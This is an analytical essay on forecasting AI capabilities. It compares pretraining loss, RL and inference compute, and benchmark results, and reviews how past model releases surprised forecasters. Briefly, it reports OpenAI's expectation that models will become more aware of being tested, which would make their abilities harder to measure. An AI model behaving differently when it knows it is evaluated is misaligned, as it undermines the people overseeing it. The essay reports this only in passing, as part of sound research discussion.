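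Hu and colleagues also report a less prominent comparison that is stronger evidence against using average loss to predict benchmark scores. They built one version of their predictor that saw only past scores, and another that also saw the average probability of the correct token. The version that saw only past scores did better on eight of the ten benchmarks for which they list separate results. When a model already has a meaningful score on a task, its past scores on that task seem to predict later ones better than its average loss does. But past scores can't help much with an ability that has so far scored zero. The experiments also covered only small models and the later part of a run in progress, not the jump to a run five times larger.

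Loss can improve while a benchmark score stays flat. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though loss on the answers fell by 31% over the same range. On simple arithmetic, loss fell by a similar amount, but accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

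The flat result looks more like the early part of an emergence curve, before scores start to rise, than the capability ceiling Marín calls it. All of these models used well under 10^23 FLOP, and Wei and colleagues had found that models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached several times that amount. Larger models have since done well on it. The measurement is also shaky, because in a separate experiment Marín gives two of the same OPT models baseline scores of 50% and 44% on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with 20% unless the questions or the number of them differed a lot. He ran the tests in January 2024 and says he can't tell whether the pattern applies to other designs. Still, the study suggests that a 31% fall in loss can come without any visible gain on a particular test, at least for a while.

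### OpenAI's loss figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki makes the strongest recent case for treating loss as the main sign of progress. He matches the loss of OpenAI's models with the abilities that appeared at about the same time:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
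| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A recent model he doesn't name | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | 50–51% | Further "transformative" abilities, which he can't name |

(The probabilities assume natural logarithms, as before.)

The mathematical results are Pachocki's best example of a sudden change. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at about 0.76, the answers began to arrive one after another. Pachocki, who used to work in mathematics and related fields, found this surreal. He thinks AI could make a similar leap in pretraining research as soon as 2027. That would affect the pace of progress, because better pretraining methods would produce better models to do the next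 round of research.

Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects something important to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what it will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for it. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested, which could make new abilities harder to measure.

To reach that range, the loss would have to fall by another 0.06 to 0.08. That would take about five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain report for the period since February 2026, or roughly three years at the earlier rate.

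Gwern complained in 2021 that loss doesn't show how useful a model is. He was discussing a different measure, bits per character on a standard set of news text, and he saw no way to tell from the numbers why a model at 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. Someone could predict from the graph how much computing time the next small improvement would take, but not whether the model would be able to break into computers or support a profitable company. He suspected that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which improves sharply at its own point. If so, the average can be easy to extrapolate even when the order in which the skills arrive is unknown.

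Others in that debate thought he was exaggerating. They noted that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend in loss, and that human ratings of a Google chatbot had improved in almost a straight line with its loss. They asked anyone who expected jumps to name one in advance so people could bet on it. The challenge was fair, but OpenAI's figures suggest that Gwern was right about prediction, because OpenAI had years of private data on its own losses and its chief scientist still matched abilities to those losses only afterwards. Yudkowsky said of the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted where on it each ability would fall.

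Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. He doesn't suggest a first limit or a date, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss, so any limit would be a cautious guess about where to stop and examine the models.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the fact that no one cares about predicting the next token for its own sake. PYMNTS reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too.

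The floor is a more serious problem for forecasts, because OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss on its code can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, the graph will flatten while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. How big a step the range of 0.68 to 0.70 represents therefore depends on a number that nobody has:

| If the floor is | Reducible loss removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Reducible loss removed from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 |
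|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8–11% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 23–31% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 38–50% |

If the floor is zero, the next step is little more than half the size of the last one, but if the floor is 0.6, the next step could be just as large. Much of what people mean by AGI might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from noise on a test set of ordinary size. In that case, loss would seem to have almost stopped falling just as the most important abilities arrived.

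### The flat stretch before 2026

OpenAI's graph also includes a long period in which ability rose while loss barely changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined its data points and found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss began to fall steadily again with GPT-5.3. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon of leading models would have grown about 25-fold at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work after pretraining, including training models to reason before they answer, which doesn't lower their loss.

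The flat stretch may reflect slower growth in pretraining compute. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. Transformer attributes the break in that pattern to a shortage of chips in early 2025 and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. A company that wasn't putting much more compute into pretraining had less reason to expect its loss to fall.

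Part of the shape may still come from the measurement. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Zvi doubts that Ord is right but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of test data. He also mentions a concern about the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that.

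The direction of the error would depend on how the new tokeniser divides OpenAI's code. If it uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token is harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 1.01 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4, but the change of unit would hide the improvement, so the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would be less flat than it looks. The change of tokeniser would not affect the fall during 2026 as long as the models compared share a tokeniser.

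The choice of test text may also distort the results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. For the same reason, a newer model trained on a larger share of code could score better on this test without improving as much at everything else.

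### Cause or coincidence

Even if the figures are accurate, they come from one company and include only three losses paired with known abilities. Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts it shows that lower loss caused them, because almost everything about AI models improves over time. The model at 0.76 probably also differed from its predecessors in its later training and in how long it could reason. Pachocki also chose the abilities after seeing them, so if the models had become good at something else, the table could have listed that instead.

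A cleaner test would give the same further training to two models with different losses, or compare models with similar losses from different companies. Microsoft has provided the beginnings of the second comparison. In a statement Zvi quotes, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman reports that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819, which he says is close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies use the same tokeniser.

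If loss determines what later training can bring out, a finished product built on MAI-2 Base should be able to match GPT-5.6 Sol. Falling short wouldn't refute the idea, because Microsoft might be worse at the later training. A match on a wide range of tasks would be better evidence for Pachocki's view than another point on OpenAI's own graph.

Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* covers remarks that Suleyman made to employees in October, as reported by Business Insider. He said that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute. This was an internal claim about a competitor, and the later phrase "same ballpark" is more modest. If the claim is roughly true and refers to the same model, a forecaster who knew only the size of the two runs would have expected Microsoft's model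 to be clearly worse. Loss would have given a better estimate, because it reflects both compute and algorithm quality.

Few other companies can make the same comparison, since most use their own tokenisers and don't have OpenAI's code. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

*bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)*

Dividing a model's total error over a text by the text's length gives a measure that doesn't depend on how the model splits the text into tokens. To compare models this way, developers would still need a common set of test documents that none of them had trained on.

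A much lower loss didn't improve everything about OpenAI's newest models. Zvi describes the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems, often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also reports that most of the feedback has been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more to do to make the models nice to work with. The fault may lie in the training after pretraining, whose effects a base model's loss doesn't measure.

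## Compute spent after pretraining

A developer can also spend extra compute on reinforcement learning (RL), or on letting a finished model reason for longer. Either can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Tests of loss don't let the model reason before it predicts the text, and RL rewards correct final answers whether or not the words leading to them resemble human writing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) argues that pretraining loss may therefore offer little guidance as inference compute grows, and that researchers need to study accuracy on tasks directly.

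OpenAI gave evidence of both effects in 2024, when it announced its reasoning model o1. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces the two charts, which show o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising with the compute spent on RL in one and the compute spent on each question in the other. Both charts have logarithmic scales for compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again.

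### The reinforcement learning loop

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, train models on mathematics problems with a loop of this kind:

1. Some of the chips, called generators, run the current model on a batch of problems and produce 16 attempts at each.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
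3. For each problem, the algorithm subtracts the average reward from the reward of each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The other chips, called trainers, adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.
5. The generators receive the new parameters and the loop starts again.

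The model gets little feedback for this much computation. In the standard setup, an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, so 16 attempts can take about 230,000 tokens and yield only 16 right-or-wrong grades. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would give the model a correction for each one.

Some problems yield nothing at all. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and step 3 gives zero for each. When a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of this is

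*chance that all 16 attempts fail = (1 − p)^16*

The share of problems that give no feedback is 19% if the model's success rate *p* is 10%, 85% if *p* is 1% and 98% if *p* is 0.1%. A better pretrained model can suddenly make RL worthwhile. If its success rate on hard problems rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of those problems that give any feedback rises from about 2% to 15%, although the change would barely show up in a test of the pretrained model.

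Longer tasks require more compute for each mark. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports figures from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. An agent that receives one mark at the end of each task therefore needs about a thousand times more tokens per mark for hour-long tasks than for minute-long ones. Long attempts are also more likely to end in a fault or hit a length limit before they yield a mark, according to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026).

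### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to study how scores rise with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best training recipe, B was about 2. With that value, the formula gives:

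| RL compute | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 20% | 14 points |
| C_mid | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 4 points |

Doubling the length of an RL run can therefore bring a large improvement or almost none, depending on how far the run has gone. Outsiders rarely know where a developer is on its curve, but the developer can find out. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the results over the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction.

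That is an extrapolation to only twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. It also compares the S-curve with a formula in which the score rises by the same amount with each doubling and never levels off. Both fitted the measured scores almost perfectly, because most RL runs stop long before a ceiling becomes visible. A forecaster with data from only the early part of a run therefore can't tell whether ten times more compute would help a lot.

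The ceiling, A, also depends on the training setup. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but led to a higher final score. A larger pretrained model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer that changes any of these could beat a forecast correctly fitted to its previous run.

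RL compute can also jump by more than pretraining compute, because it started from a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Using ten times as much RL compute would have increased the total by only about a third. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. In pretraining, a developer would struggle to get even five times the expected compute in one step. RL compute can't keep growing this fast for long, because once it matches pretraining compute, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total.

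### New abilities or existing ones

If reinforcement learning (RL) only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps improving. If RL creates new abilities, a developer could keep making progress through RL alone.

In RL, a model gets no useful feedback on a problem until at least one attempt succeeds, so RL usually strengthens something the model can already do occasionally. This favours OpenAI's account, in which most of what follows pretraining is elicitation. The small amount of compute used in R1-Zero's RL and the higher ceiling of the larger pretrained model also fit that account.

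Researchers can test whether RL creates new abilities by giving the pretrained model many attempts at a problem. Suppose the model solves it 1% of the time, which gives it a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, the model has become much more reliable at something it could already do. RL would have created an ability if the trained model could solve problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

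According to Khatri and colleagues, researchers on a project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The ProRL researchers claim that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. On some benchmarks it did as well as larger models. The claim about new strategies is hard to prove, because a strategy that the original model never produces in a thousand attempts might appear in a million.

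DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so its skill can't have come from human text or human games. But every game of Go ends with a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of them. RL on language models can work similarly when there are problems of every difficulty, since learning the easier ones may raise the success rate on harder ones above zero. When such problems are scarce, or nobody can mark the answers, RL is more likely to be limited to what the model learned in pretraining.

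Forecasters can expect surprises without settling the dispute. Raising a model's success rate on a single step from 1% to 60% would count as elicitation, but it could let the model sometimes complete a ten-step job that it practically never completed before.

### Longer reasoning

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two ways to spend inference compute. In sequential reasoning, a model extends or revises one line of thought. In parallel reasoning, it makes many separate attempts, and a vote or check picks the answer. AlphaGo Zero shows how much sequential reasoning can add. Its neural network played Go well on its own, much better when it could search through possible moves before playing, and better still with more search time.

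In a study for AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how inference compute affects results on seven benchmarks. The limit per attempt was 5–30 million tokens in mathematics, programming, medicine and general knowledge, 10 to 1,000 times more than usual. In two cybersecurity tests it was 50 or 100 million. When a model ran short of working memory, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

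The Decoder reports that success rates on programming tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with more than ten million. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model succeeded at it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at ten million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

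On a medical benchmark, by contrast, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Some of the gains may be larger than a user would see, because the model learned whether each submitted answer was correct in half of the main experiments and all of the cybersecurity tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most in general knowledge and in one of the programming tests.

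AISI's token counts also suggest roughly how task length grows with token budget. If a one-hour task takes about a million tokens and a 40-hour task about a billion, ten times as many tokens would cover tasks roughly 3.4 times as long. This holds only for tasks within the model's ability, since a larger budget doesn't help an agent that is stuck.

### Scores at different budgets

*EdgeBench* (2026) contains the most detailed data on long runs. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, collected 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. An AI agent works on its own files, runs its own tests and submits its work to a hidden judge, which sends back scores or comments. The researchers ran five models three times on each task for 12 hours, and some for longer, for a total of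 about 38,000 hours. They counted the best result so far, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

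GPT-5.4 did almost as well in six hours as GPT-5.5, released a month later, did in two, so tripling the time helped about as much as moving to the next model. But the gains shrink as runs get longer. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and 3.2 when it doubled from six to twelve.

The average scores follow a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

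*score = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)*

This is nearly the same formula as for RL, with hours of work in place of training compute. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs with a typical error of less than one point. The formula also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

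Progress on a single task is much less regular. On one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after the agent found the main source of its error. A forecaster can therefore predict the average over many tasks fairly well, but not when an agent will complete a particular one.

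Newer models also improve more in the same amount of time. On 18 tasks where first attempts scored about equally badly, the gain over the next two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The gain can't keep growing at this rate because the score has a maximum, but McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. A test with a small, fixed budget may therefore miss a growing share of the progress.

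A newer benchmark, FrontierML, sets budgets in dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Induction Labs gives agents 12 hours for each of 21 machine learning tasks and $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three budgets, a gain of about 10 points for every tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose only from 25.5 to 29.6 between the $10 and $200 budgets. The results don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because in 28% of runs the agents spent part of the budget on training new models or components.

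### Reasoning beyond the training budget

Scores like these don't show how far a model can keep improving beyond the token budgets used in its training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two cases. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL. More reasoning might help only up to that limit, or it might keep helping at a million or a billion tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

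His exact definition ignores rare outliers. He sets a limit N so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks using no more than N each. He then describes compute extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement ends. The slope is the number *p* in

*performance with compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))*

where *f* is the curve fitted to budgets below N. For example, if a model scores 60% at N, and the curve implies 80% at ten times N, an actual score of 70% gives a slope of 0.5.

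Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps just in some fields. He expects high ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress, and in many cases no absolute ceiling. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much compute developers use per task in training. Even EdgeBench's 72-hour runs would not count as extrapolation if a model had trained on attempts of that length.

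Small experiments with open models avoid this problem. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, with at most 50 steps per attempt. When they allowed it 100 steps afterwards, it did better, mainly on the hardest tasks and on apps that were not used in training. A model can therefore benefit from more steps than it was allowed in training, though this doubling is far below the thousandfold or millionfold ceilings that Tillman considers possible.

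### Surprises from models already in use

If performance stops improving beyond some amount of compute, testers can find a model's full ability by giving it that much. If performance keeps improving, the model's ability depends on how much someone will spend, and that spending can rise long after the model's release. A company might spend a million dollars on a single problem, or the price of inference might fall tenfold, so that ordinary users can afford ten times as much reasoning. Either could raise capabilities unexpectedly without a new training run. Forecasters should therefore attach a budget to each milestone, such as a one-month time horizon at a tenth of the human cost. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability at many budgets for a similar reason.

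Whether people will pay for the extra reasoning depends on what a person would charge for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference bills can rise for two reasons. AI systems may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more with human workers, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second reduces AI's cost advantage over people. If an AI system does a job for $5 that a person would do for $500, its user can spend up to 100 times as much before the person becomes cheaper, but if the system already costs $400, the user can spend only 25% more.

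METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results, from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, though this figure is very uncertain. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated low horizons, between $0 and $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of only 1–1.5%. People had already optimised the program heavily, which made further gains difficult, so horizons may well be higher on easier problems.

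Some agents don't use all the budget they have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. Nobody could automatically score intermediate progress on these questions, and Tillman also expects extra compute to help least when that is the case.

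### Faster inference chips

Lower prices let a user run more agents at once, while faster chips let each agent do more thinking before a deadline, and the two are not equivalent. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1, because each run had to start from nothing. Agents that cooperate may waste less work than separate runs do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested small organisations of agents on 49 EdgeBench tasks. After 12 hours, organisations with four hired agents averaged 0.198, only slightly better than the 0.185 of a single agent.

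If a chip generated tokens twice as fast, an agent could do up to four hours of work in two hours. For Opus 4.8 on EdgeBench, that would raise the two-hour score from 39.0 to at most 45.7. The gain would be smaller in practice, since agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run and for the judge to respond.

Faster inference also shortens RL, because the model must finish its attempts before the trainers can use them. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates. If every attempt took 12 hours and each update had to wait for new attempts, that many updates would take ten years. Their method lets the trainers get up to eight updates ahead of the generators, which would cut the run to about 15 months. Chips that generated tokens three times as fast could reduce that to five months, if the attempts consisted entirely of generating tokens. Extra generators would produce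 more attempts in parallel but would not finish any of them sooner. Training on day-long tasks is therefore one of the few cases in which faster hardware could save a developer more than six months on a single run.

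## Which large runs surprised forecasters

Longer training, faster chips and longer reasoning could each bring AI capabilities sooner than forecast. The large models released since 2020 give some idea of how often this has happened and how much compute contributed.

A fair test compares a model with a forecast made beforehand, but few people wrote one down. For most of these models, the only recorded expectation is a trend line or a guess based on the model's name, so the last two columns of the table are judgements.

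| Model | Training compute | Expectation | Result | Direction of surprise | Share explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 100 times GPT-2's | OpenAI's scaling law predicted the loss, but not the abilities | Loss near the prediction; learned new tasks from a few examples | Up | Most |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | OpenAI predicted its loss and programming scores | Both near the prediction; large gains on exams | Up for the public, small for OpenAI | Much of the gain, little of the surprise |
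| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 1–6 × 10^26 (estimate) | Many users hoped for another leap like GPT-4 | Better than GPT-4o, but worse at mathematics than cheaper reasoning models | Down | The gain, but not the disappointment |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Undisclosed; less than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate | The pattern of earlier names implied a far larger run | Time horizon near the trend | Compute far below expectations, ability about as expected | Little |
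| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Undisclosed | Anthropic's earlier trend | A jump in cyber tests; near the trend on the ECI | Up or none, depending on the measure | Unknown, possibly most |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | Undisclosed | OpenAI did not know which abilities to expect | Results on open problems in mathematics; complaints about everyday use | Up in mathematics, down in usability | Unknown |

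### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

GPT-3 was a surprise partly because of the size of its training run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compares it with earlier language models, the largest of which was Google's T5. T5 had come out seven months earlier and used about a tenth as much compute. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the largest run would have grown only 2.3-fold in seven months, so GPT-3 used about four times as much compute as expected from the trend. That is about a year's growth, and close to the fivefold increase a developer might manage today.

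GPT-3's loss was close to what OpenAI's scaling law predicted, but its abilities surprised people more. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could perform tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, such as adding three-digit numbers, which it got right about 80% of the time.

Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate is that GPT-4 used about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. At the usual growth rate, training compute would have increased by a factor of 55 in the almost three years between the two releases, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected a run of about this size. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. Anyone surprised by that improvement had misjudged how capable a model trained with that much compute would be.

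GPT-4.5 is the usual example of a large run that disappointed. Epoch AI's estimates of its chip count and training time imply that it used between 6 and 29 times the compute of GPT-4, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned at the release that the model would not "crush benchmarks". It scored 37% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. But o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 87% on the same problems. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within five months.

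GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, so its disappointing reception doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. Nobody had publicly forecast how much better it should be. It disappointed people because OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve the scores they cared about. A forecaster can correctly predict how extra pretraining will affect a model but misjudge demand for it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than forecast. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4, in line with the earlier GPT models, would have meant a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who knew this but considered only pretraining would have expected a worse model. Yet METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 less than four months earlier. This equals one doubling every six months, slightly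 faster than the long-run rate of one every seven months.

Reasoning models were probably the largest upward surprise of these years, and they did not depend on a record pretraining run. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested several curves against four measures of ability. On three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit used separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning. The scores of reasoning models started higher than those of other models and rose two to three times as fast.

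### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It did so much better than earlier models in cybersecurity tests that many people took it as evidence of faster progress in general. Mythos also made a large gain on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the size of that gain. If the title's figures are right, Mythos was at least six months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, just enough to count as timeline-affecting.

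On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which compares all developers, Mythos was close to the existing trend. Anthropic had been behind on this index, so Mythos could be far above the company's own trend without being far above the trend across developers. The date when some developer first reaches a milestone depends more on the frontier than on any one company's progress. An index of many benchmarks can also hide a jump in a single field such as cybersecurity.

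Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations for the gain:

- It might be a fluke, since one model says little about a trend.
- Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large factor, which would bring future abilities forward once but could not continue at the same rate.
- AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
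- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could progress three times as fast.

He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos seems to cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, training would take five times the compute, which is about eight months of the industry's growth in effective compute. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, training would take 25 times the compute, or 15 months of growth. A larger run could therefore account for the whole gain on Anthropic's index.

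The price is weak evidence, though, because a company can charge more for a model when chips are scarce or customers are willing to pay. Anthropic credited human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the people involved and confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from AI, but it withheld the details. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining. Better research and a bigger run could easily both have contributed.

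Later models are a better guide to whether Mythos was a one-time jump or a change in the pace of progress. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released that spring, stayed near the company's earlier trend, which is consistent with the jump coming mostly from Mythos's size. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that this reading was still defensible in November based on Anthropic's public models alone, but became untenable when METR published scores for unreleased ones.

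### OpenAI's models of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, when it also published its loss series, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute for either model.

GPT-6 Astra was not a surprise as measured by the ECI. Scores rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. This is only a rough check, because the two intervals rest on three models. Someone who forecast the index accurately would still have missed the most important new ability, solving open mathematics problems, where OpenAI's results surprised its own chief scientist.

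### How forecasters have scored

Panels of forecasters have mostly expected too little from AI. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for the following June. He reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

| Test | Forecast | Best result by end of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
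| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
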